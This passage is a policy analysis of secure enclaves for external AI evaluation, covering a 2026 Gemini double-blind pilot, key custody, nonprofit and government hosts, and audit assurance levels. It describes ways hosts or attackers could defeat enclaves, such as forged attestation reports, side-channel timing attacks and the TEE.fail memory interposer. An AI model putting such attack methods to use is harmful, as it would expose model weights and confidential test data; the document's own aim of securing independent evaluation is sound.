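In the general scheme, outsiders can rebuild every layer of the enclave's software above the chipmaker's firmware and get the same fingerprint, and an agreed list restricts any hidden code. The pilot met neither condition. Outsiders cannot reproduce Google's builds, and AVERI could not inspect all of the Gemini code or hold it to the list, because the code relied on proprietary methods that the team judged too much work to replace. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing these limits.

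Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who wanted proof that Google could not see the prompts had to rely on Google for it. Isaac and colleagues write without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is a fair description of normal operation, but the technical paper does not support the stronger claim that Google could not see them if it were determined to.

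Accidental leaks are the more common worry, though, and the pilot did well at preventing them. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Most leaks of this kind can happen without bad intent, when somebody later collects a log as training data. An enclave that keeps the prompts out of Google's logs prevents these leaks even if the evaluator has to trust some of Google's software.

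Publishing a fingerprint of the weights would have made the pilot's result more useful. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave computes a fingerprint of the model and publishes it with the audit result. A customer's later session runs in another enclave, which will not load a model whose fingerprint doesn't match. The pilot's seven steps include nothing like this, so a score from it would apply only to whatever weights Google supplied that day.

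### The rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material: GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), each organization set up a small server cluster for its own assets, and both connected to an enclave on Microsoft Azure with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

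A researcher could look at mock versions of the model and the questions, write the test against them and submit the code. Staff on each side then reviewed and signed it. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4 per cent, and people spent the rest reading and agreeing.

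Trask and colleagues took this as a baseline for how long it takes two organizations to govern a computation together. It is probably too low, because reviewers who know that the model is public and the data worthless have little reason to argue, and the measurement left out the time before the call. When the partners moved to real assets in 2026, legal agreements and code review were still the bottleneck, but the partners have not published how long these took. Participants in 2024 asked for something like the padlock web browsers show for secure sites, in place of the technical detail they had to check. The 2026 team still lists this as a goal.

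In the rehearsal, the researcher could see the whole model architecture, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code. Certified redactions are meant to keep both secret, but they could not be fully applied to Gemini in the pilot.

The rehearsal was more demanding than Google's 2026 arrangement in one respect. Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator, and it was a major investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. If Anthropic had supplied a real model, it would have had to trust the enclave to keep the weights from Microsoft. Google didn't have to do this because its weights stayed on its own machines.

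### When the cloud company has a stake in the model

The enclave's hard task in the pilot was to hide the prompts from Google, which owned the model, the building and the attestation service. Hiding Gemini's weights from Google Cloud protected nothing, since Google made them. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, but because Google verified the attestation reports, it might not have needed a chipmaker's help to pass off a false one. OpenMined supplied the software that managed approvals, but it isn't fully independent of Google, as Andrew Trask, the paper's first author, lists affiliations with both.

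Meta's experience shows why an outsider should examine a system in which one company holds this many roles. WhatsApp processes some messages in enclaves that are supposed to keep the text from Meta itself. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a design that had looked sound enough to build. Several of the issues undermined the promise of privacy. To its credit, Meta wanted the audit and has patched the flaws. Trail of Bits concludes that any input the enclave fails to measure or check can give an attacker a way in.

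Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. A cloud company with such a stake has no obvious reason to steal the weights, but it would lose money if a test went badly, and it earns fees each time a customer uses the model. Falsifying a result would be reckless. The company could much more easily delay the test by saying that no confidential machines are free until after the release, and nobody could prove its motive.

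The weights are most at risk when the host is a rival, which could learn from the architecture as well as copy the model. The evaluator's questions are still at risk too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models, and any of them could use a private benchmark from a competitor's test to raise its own scores. An evaluator therefore has reason to hide its questions from every large cloud company, whichever developer's model is in the enclave. Google is the extreme case because it makes Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and has also invested in Anthropic.

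Amazon both hosts Nitro Enclaves and designs the hardware behind them, so a customer has to trust one company in both roles, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges of its own prototype. The usual argument for enclaves assumes instead that the host and the chipmaker are different companies that would have to conspire to break in.

It proposes running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that anyone who distrusts Amazon can rely on the result from Intel or AMD. This makes a false result much harder to produce, but it makes a leak easier, because each machine holds a copy of the secrets and breaking any one enclave exposes them. That tradeoff seems reasonable when the secrets are disposable test questions, but not when they are a developer's most valuable weights.

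An easier improvement is already available. Since June 2026, customers of Google's Confidential Space have been able to use Intel's verification service instead of Google's, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). Intel then checks the enclave before anyone releases a key to it. This would have removed one of the pilot's main weaknesses, and evaluators could reasonably insist on it next time.

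### Developers already keep weights on these clouds

Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI serve Anthropic's Claude to business customers, and Microsoft's Azure serves OpenAI's models. Each service must keep the weights on the cloud company's machines. Leading developers have therefore decided that contracts, security reviews and commercial self-interest make a large cloud company safe enough to hold some of their most valuable property, even when that company is a direct competitor, as Google is to Anthropic.

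If a cloud already serves a model, adding an enclave for evaluators in the same cloud adds very little to the risk that the host will steal the model. A developer who still refuses outside access must have another reason, such as concern about the evaluator's code, the data that would leave the enclave, or the staff time required.

The argument does not apply to every model. Evaluators often want to study models that are not sold through a cloud, either because they have not been released yet or because the developer keeps them for internal use. Serving customers also brings in revenue that helps justify the risk, whereas an evaluation brings in little or none. A white-box evaluator also wants to run unfamiliar code alongside the weights, while a paying customer sends prompts through a narrow interface that the developer or the cloud controls.

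Most serving contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell how far the weights are hidden from the cloud's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes hiding them as a potential benefit of enclaves and presents a design for doing so. The design would also suit evaluations, because it assumes that the developer, the user and the cloud company do not trust one another.

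### Where to keep the key

Most of the protection in that design depends on where the developer keeps the decryption key. The easiest place is the cloud company's own key-management service, which can be set to release a key only to an approved enclave. But anyone with enough authority over the account can change that rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the rule and decrypts the weights outside the enclave. The cloud company could do much the same.

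Some clouds let customers bring their own keys. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that customers must still trust the cloud's service to follow the rules, because that service handles the key.

The developer could instead run a key service on its own premises or with a different cloud company. The host then never controls the key, but the developer has to build the service well, expose it to an outside network and check attestation reports correctly. A failure at either company, or in the connection between them, also stops the work, which may be tolerable for an evaluation lasting a few days. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved session needs it, which suits occasional research better than a product with millions of users.

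The most secure option is to generate the key inside an enclave and never let it out. The think tank RAND recommends this for models so dangerous that states might try to steal them. This is difficult to engineer, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

If an old version of the enclave software has a flaw and the key service still accepts that version's fingerprint, an attacker can start that version and use the flaw to reach the weights. Every approval should therefore expire when the study ends.

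### What physical possession allows

ANSSI thinks enclaves are worth having because they make it harder for one customer to spy on another through shared hardware, and because they are the only hardware protection on the market against a prying administrator. But it advises customers who regard the cloud company itself as potentially hostile not to rely on them. It says these customers should instead find a cloud company they trust, or use dedicated machines in a building with proper physical security.

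Software is part of the reason. The cloud company supplies the firmware that runs first in a confidential virtual machine, the kind of enclave the 2026 pilot used, and often will not let customers review it. The chip measures what is in memory at the start, but the host can add more memory afterwards without changing the measurement. Checks also tend to stop once the operating system has loaded, before the customer's own program starts. When ANSSI published its paper in October 2025, no cloud offering for these machines let a customer verify everything from the firmware to its own program, and a rogue administrator could have inserted code at any point left unverified.

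A hostile host can also attack without changing any code. It controls when the enclave runs, so it can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and infer secrets from the enclave's pattern of activity. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to do this, some of which chipmakers do not claim to prevent.

Chipmakers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves are designed to resist. The memory chips sit outside the processor, and although their contents are encrypted, someone with physical access to the machine can intercept or tamper with the traffic between memory and processor. Later in October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a cheap device to a server's memory. They extracted the keys used for attestation on Intel machines. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the enclave,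 but not the processor's own attestation key.

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine. An attacker with the key can sign a report stating that an ordinary, readable computer is a genuine enclave, without ever touching the machine assigned to the study. Because the signature is valid and the fingerprint is the expected one, the developer's key service sends the key for the weights. Each report also identifies the individual processor, so developers can reduce this risk by refusing reports from any processor not on a list agreed beforehand. The attack would then have to come from someone with access to the listed machines, and most of those people work for the cloud company.

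How serious this risk is depends on what the enclave holds. ANSSI cites attacks by researchers and names no cloud company that has used one on a customer. A company caught doing so would put its whole business at risk, so few evaluators need to worry that Google will physically attack an enclave to steal 2,000 test questions. But if the enclave holds the weights of a model that could help build weapons, a state could try to recruit data centre staff or serve the cloud company with a disclosure order. RAND's recommendations, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, require enclaves for models at that level to include protection against physical attack. A rented enclave does not provide this by itself, so the building and its guards must.

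### What customers can rent

By late 2026, customers could choose between different confidential GPUs, though some clouds offered more choice than others. The main documented configurations are listed below.

| Service | Enclave hardware | Status or documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, A3 machines | Intel processor, NVIDIA H100 | Used in the 2026 pilot; Confidential Space support for this GPU generation is generally available |
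| Google Cloud, G4 machines | AMD processor, NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | In preview from June 2026, in every region with ordinary G4 machines |
| Google Cloud, for Apple | Intel processor, NVIDIA Blackwell | Runs part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
| Microsoft Azure | AMD processor, NVIDIA H100 | Used in the 2024 rehearsal |
| Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Amazon's own system, without a GPU in the enclave | Used for the *Attestable Audits* prototype |

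The last of these is suitable only for small models, because a large one runs far too slowly without a GPU.

In spring 2025 Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test Confidential Space together with Intel's verification service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* covers Google's A3 machines, which combine an Intel processor with an H100, as the pilot did. It confirmed that the basic isolation and attestation work as intended, but found security shortcomings that still need attention. These results are encouraging for an evaluator worried about mistakes, but less so for one worried about a deliberate attack by the host, which ANSSI regards as beyond what the technology can stop.

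Apple's arrangement with Google is the most interesting precedent, because the two companies compete in phones and Apple has promised its users that nobody else can read their data. Apple agreed to use Google's machines with protections that include host software the two companies developed together and made open source. Lugani and Narjala present this as a way for outsiders to verify the system. It partly addresses ANSSI's complaint that customers cannot review the code beneath their enclaves, and it suggests that bargaining power is as much of an obstacle as engineering. A small evaluation group renting one machine has no bargaining power, but a developer that spends billions of dollars a year with the same cloud company could ask for similar terms on the group's behalf.

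## Could a neutral nonprofit hold or operate the enclave?

A nonprofit has no model to sell, so it would not have had Google's conflict of interest in the double-blind pilot. It also has far less money than a cloud company, and chipmakers don't design hardware to meet its needs. How much these disadvantages matter depends on the nonprofit's role. People who call for a neutral host may mean a body that owns a guarded data centre, or one that rents a machine and reads the evaluator's code before it runs.

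### Owning, operating or only testing

A nonprofit could hold the weights on its own machines, operate an enclave on rented ones, or only test models on someone else's host. No nonprofit has publicly reported holding a frontier developer's closed weights on its own machines.

METR only does testing. At the start of 2026, AVERI planned to do even less. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its founder, Miles Brundage, called it a think tank with no interest in conducting audits. Seven months later AVERI was testing Gemini in the pilot, though that was more a trial of a method than an audit. MLCommons took part as the owner of confidential material, contributing prompts it had held in reserve and needed to keep secret.

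OpenMined comes closest to operating the enclave, because its software managed the submissions and approvals in the pilot. OpenMined accurately describes this role as orchestration, since a full operator would also decide whom to admit and which results could leave.

Universities have gone further, though only with open models. A team at Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers study the internals of large models remotely. According to NDIF, its computing capacity comes from NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The service's operator and the owner of its machines are therefore separate bodies.

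### Escrow and the problem of proving deletion

The simplest neutral host works like an escrow agent holding the money during a house sale. The developer sends it a copy of the model, and the evaluator sends it the questions. The host runs the test on its own machines, reports the score and deletes everything.

Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, similarly scores competitors' models on data the competitors never see. The American standards agency NIST has a programme in which developers can voluntarily submit models for testing on hidden data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In both cases the host also controls the test data, so only the developer has to trust an outside party, whereas an escrow body needs the trust of both the developer and the owner of the test data.

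Deletion is the weak step. The escrow body can overwrite its disks, shred them in front of witnesses and sign a certificate, but this only covers the copies the witnesses know about. If an employee copied the weights to another drive on the second day, that copy would survive. Heavy contractual penalties would help deter such copying, but a nonprofit with few assets can't pay much.

If the disks only ever hold encrypted weights, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including any that nobody listed. The parties then need to know only whether someone copied the key or took the decrypted weights from memory during the test. An administrator could have done either on an ordinary server.

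With a hardware enclave, the parties can check the software before they send anything. If the software has no way to export the key or the weights, and the chip resists attack, the host never has a readable copy to delete. This check is much better evidence than a promise after the test that the copy was deleted. The enclave also adds almost nothing to the running time of question-and-answer tests, so a nonprofit running those has little reason to ask the parties to rely on such a promise.

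Deleting everything also makes a disputed result hard to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) want auditors to document their work so that another auditor could reproduce it. An escrow body could meet most of this need by keeping fingerprints of the weights and the questions. If the developer later contested a score, both sides could resubmit their files, and the fingerprints would show whether the files had changed.

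Moving the model can also be inconvenient, because developers build their software around their own systems and the escrow body would have to reproduce enough of that setup to make the model behave normally. It could instead send staff to supervise the test in the developer's data centre, but then the developer owns the machines and can switch them off.

### Who pays the neutral party?

OpenMined's largest acknowledged commitment in this area comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has supported its secure-evaluation work for several years. Google, Microsoft, Twitter (now X) and Meta's PyTorch project gave early support to its software. Google later owned both the model and the machines in the pilot. The early money is weak evidence of influence today, but an evaluator choosing an operator would want to know about it.

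AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes standards auditors could check companies against. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also given money, though no executives have. None of these donors obviously wants lenient tests. A developer might complain of the opposite bias, since an insurer that writes standards benefits when more companies have to meet them.

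The larger worry is that funding is concentrated in one donor, Coefficient Giving, which supports both the supplier of the pilot's software and one of the pilot's two evaluators. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists a $22.7 million donation from Coefficient Giving to the research nonprofit in October 2026. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in outside testing, an operator and evaluators that depended on its grants could run short of money in the same year.

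Funding also matters when a nonprofit writes the rules for access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) disclose that Google supported their RUSI taskforce report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They add that their views are not necessarily Google's, and they call outside evaluation essential. Their seven risk categories all concern damage that access could do, such as model theft or stolen credentials, and none covers the risk that a test is too shallow to find a danger. A report about security would probably have this focus whoever paid for it, but a host that based its admission rules on this list alone would start from the developer's concerns.

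People also move between these organizations. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. OpenMined thanks him and William Isaac of Google DeepMind among the people who have guided its software over the years, so the intermediary had earlier ties to both the founder of one evaluator and a researcher at the company under test. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and would bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit. But they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions, because otherwise there may be too few qualified people.

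Control of the board could matter more than any of this, since a developer's executive with a vote could influence admissions even if the developer gave no money. NDIF's external advisory board has eleven members, all from universities or their computing centres, but it only advises. An operator of closed weights would need the people who can dismiss its director to be equally independent of developers.

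Even if its board has no conflicts of interest, the operator would depend on developers for access. An evaluator who falls out with a developer can still study open models or use the public interface, but an operator of an enclave for closed weights has nothing to operate if developers won't provide them. The operator writes no findings that it could soften, but it does rule on exports, and refusing a doubtful one will rarely upset a developer, which gives it an incentive to refuse.

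The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. By their account, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay must not depend on the results. They must also be free to choose their own methods. These rules suit an organization that tests models, but the useful rules for an enclave operator would require it to treat applicants equally, review code by a deadline, and give written reasons for every export it refuses.

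Charging developers would reduce the need for donors. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges organisations working on frontier models, to avoid subsidising private companies, and gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. But there are few frontier developers to charge. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from six frontier developers would get 16.7 per cent from each.

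Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A developer's payment would then not be tied to the result of its own assessment. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so someone else should decide who gets the money.

### What would an auditor need from the host?

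Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how far readers can rely on an audit. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-4 the auditor should be able to detect active deception by the company. The proposal also calls for auditors to handle sensitive assets in secure environments where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. It does not assign a type of facility to each level, but the access requirements suggest one for each.

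| Level | Access the auditor needs | Likely place of work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with chains of thought, output probabilities and the option to turn off filters | The developer's interface | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | An enclave for the model, visits for the rest | $1 million or more |
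| AAL-3, several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | An enclave and a lasting presence at the company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, continuous | Inspection of weights and deployed systems, tamper-evident logs, short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips | The developer's own data centres, probably with government help | Several million dollars a year |

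In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could follow by the middle of the year. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible late that year. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organizations that could earn money from audits, so there is reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend.

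A nonprofit enclave fits best at AAL-2 and for the model research in AAL-3. Above that, it is less sufficient because the audit covers a whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the best-known model is safe but misses a riskier one used internally. Auditors working in an enclave are very prone to this error because it holds only the model the developer chose to send. They can also miss changes to the filters, tools and instructions that surround the model in the real product, since a fingerprint of the weights would not reveal them.

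Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House says each will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Neither Reuters nor Stan reports any terms on where the auditors would work, how much they could see or who would hold the machines. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing the work.

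A company could therefore keep the promise by giving an accounting firm a desk in its office or by using a nonprofit enclave. Brundage and colleagues say that at AAL-3, someone other than the company under audit must pay for the audit. If the six companies pay their auditors directly, the audits can't reach that level, however good the access.

### What a university service has shown

NDIF is the best evidence that a nonprofit can run white-box research for many outsiders. The US National Science Foundation says it gave Northeastern a $9 million grant for the project. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free, and researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use it once they have an account.

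*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service works. The researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer with a program called NNsight, which turns the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to the service, where the model is already loaded. The service inserts the researcher's operations between the model's own, runs both together and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, three lines of code force three neurons in a small Llama model to a high value, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

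Formally, the model has a set of values V and a set of operations A, and the experiment has its own sets, V′ and A′. Two kinds of link join them:

- getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry values from the model into the experiment;
- setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry altered values back into the model.

An experiment may not read a value that depends on a change it hasn't made yet, because the calculation would be circular.

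In an enclave for closed weights, this design would let an operator inspect the graph before running it and limit the saved values before they left. Both checks would be easier than reading free-form code, though leaks could still occur through permitted results.

The service also meets a need that researchers apparently have even when model weights are free. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, although much better open models were available. They suggest that the engineering and computing required were part of the reason.

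But NDIF has never had to keep weights secret, because anyone can download the models it hosts. It has no developer to reassure, and it can let many researchers share one loaded model without worrying much about what leaks between them. NDIF shows that a university can manage the computing and the users, but it offers little evidence about whether a university could persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to send it a model.

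### Can a small organization protect the weights?

A nonprofit that owned its machines would have to defend the weights against thieves working for governments. Judging by AVERI's fundraising goal, a well-supported nonprofit in this field might spend about $6.5 million a year. The visitors to OpenAI used computing credits at a rate that would exhaust that budget in 14 weeks, leaving nothing for security. At least two frontier AI companies, which are much richer, have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues. A small nonprofit also could not easily insure against or repay the loss of a frontier model.

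A neutral nonprofit would also struggle to keep the machines busy. Three evaluations a year, each lasting the EU Code's 20 business days, would occupy a machine for 60 of about 260 working days. NDIF spreads its costs by sharing each model among many users, but rival developers would want separate machines and keys, and their evaluators would want their questions kept separate.

The usual reply is that the nonprofit should operate the enclave on hardware owned by a cloud company. The nonprofit would then not be left with idle machines, since it could stop paying for them when the study ends. The cloud company would also handle most of the physical security, but the hardware would again belong to companies with stakes in AI developers.

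Having a neutral nonprofit hold or operate the enclave solves less of the espionage problem than it seems to. Of the risks that Hurel and colleagues list, three stay largely with the operator: stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that continues after it should have ended. A foreign intelligence service would not need to break into the data centre if it could take over the account of the person who approves code. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each user as little access as possible, for a limited time, and designing the system on the assumption that an intruder is already inside.

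The operator should follow the same advice and never hold the decryption key alone. If the developer keeps the key and both sides must approve the software, an intruder who controls the nonprofit cannot release the weights alone. For a small nonprofit, this protection probably justifies letting the developer keep a veto, because developers are unlikely to give it the only key to a valuable model.

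With that condition, the case for a nonprofit operator is fairly strong, because legal agreements and code review have been the slowest parts of enclave work. If each of six developers negotiated with each of ten evaluators, they would need 60 agreements. With one operator and a standard contract, they would need 16, and reviewers could reuse code they had already approved.

Finding those reviewers may be the hardest part. They must understand a model's internals well enough to spot a hidden leak and be confident enough to overrule a developer that objects to a harmless export. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance skills that auditing needs, and that the companies under audit often hire them away with better pay.

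## What do government safety institutes offer as hosts, and why might developers distrust them?

Governments already employ some of the specialists that a nonprofit operator would struggle to hire. Their safety institutes test unreleased models and do not need developers' money. But an institute is part of a state, which may have its own plans for a model and can order the developer to withdraw it, as the United States did to Anthropic in June 2026. That episode gives some idea of what developers will and won't hand to a government that has power over them.

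### What the institutes receive

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's current remit under that new name, but most of its published work uses the old one.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these continue under updated terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed.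 Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. The announcement does not mention weights or say who owns the machines in those environments.

A developer can let CAISI test a model with reduced safeguards without handing over the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared a Chinese open model with three American closed ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure the closed models' maximum capabilities, CAISI used versions without the usual external filters, though the refusals trained into the models remained. It accessed these versions only through a cloud interface. Its other evaluations, especially classified ones, may work differently.

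Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has asked developers for versions that do not refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tuning through an interface, and promises not to log its tests. A developer can grant all of these without sending the weights, and whether any developer has sent them is not public. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator, public or private, who had used white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. If either institute held closed weights by then, it had apparently not published research that needed them.

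In the double-blind pilot, Gemini's weights stayed on Google's machine, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute did not take custody of them. There is no public sign that the institute has received closed weights in other work.

### Could an institute run a large model itself?

CAISI has already hosted open models. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it downloaded the weights of models from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It ran GLM-5.2, which it judged to be probably the most capable open model when it was released, on three recent kinds of NVIDIA GPU, the H200, B200 and B300.

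Because CAISI ran the model on its own, it could choose which version to test. It chose a version that stores each weight in one byte instead of two, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. The partners in the Gemini pilot published no comparable check.

Even with the weights, CAISI relied on the developer, Z.ai, for a special prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. A host that received a closed model with no help from its developer could easily underestimate the model in the same way, and would be less likely to notice if the developer had published no scores for comparison.

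UK AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same basis once its weights were public. This suggests that it wanted the weights themselves, but does not indicate whose machines it would use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test that the two institutes carried out before the open release. UK AISI also built vllm-lens, the tool for recording activations, so its staff have some of the skills that white-box hosting requires.

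These are good signs for the engineering but weak evidence about security, because anyone can download the models and a thief would gain nothing by breaking in. CAISI's servers were also "cloud-based", so a commercial company probably owned the building and the machines. If CAISI hosted closed weights the same way, it would be the operator, but the cloud company would remain the custodian, with physical access to the machines. A classified facility could change that, but the institute's current remit from NIST is to lead unclassified evaluations.

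CAISI may not want custody of model weights anyway. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security and intellectual property as possible reasons for confidentiality. The work will use PySyft, the software from the Gemini pilot, and the results are meant to inform voluntary standards. If an institute could test a model without holding the weights, it would avoid most of the burden of guarding them.

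It is harder to judge whether the institutes have the staff to host an enclave. According to NIST, CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which both companies then fixed, so the companies have reason to value the institutes' expertise. But Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts needed to approve models, according to PYMNTS. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies have undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI. Khan and the Brennan Center were criticising the wider policy, not CAISI's laboratory work, but a host also needs people to administer access and protect weights every day.

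### What the June order settled, and what it left out

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies the main role in pre-release testing. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

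The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, roughly the time that the EU Code considers appropriate for an outside evaluation.

Access under the order comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk matters particularly to a prospective host because the government's own employees could leak a model. But the order does not specify any of the protections. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer would need to get the protections written into a separate agreement.

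The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft included a compulsory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

The order does not specify where the models will be held, who will run the machines, or whether access includes the weights. A developer could apparently comply by opening an interface to government testers for a month.

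The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who explained that being unclassified did not mean that the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Most of what is public about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on people who had been briefed on it:

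- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- During the review, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them.
- Several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it.
- Officials encouraged companies to share models close to their public release, not early versions.

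The word "stored" is the nearest thing to a public statement about custody. It could mean a government building, a guarded part of the developer's own data centre or an approved cloud, and the account does not identify the owner. The preference for nearly finished models would make it more likely that the government tests what customers get, but it would be less helpful to researchers who want early checkpoints.

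The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that no outside experts can catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, so the proposal would add more expertise than independence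 from the government.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

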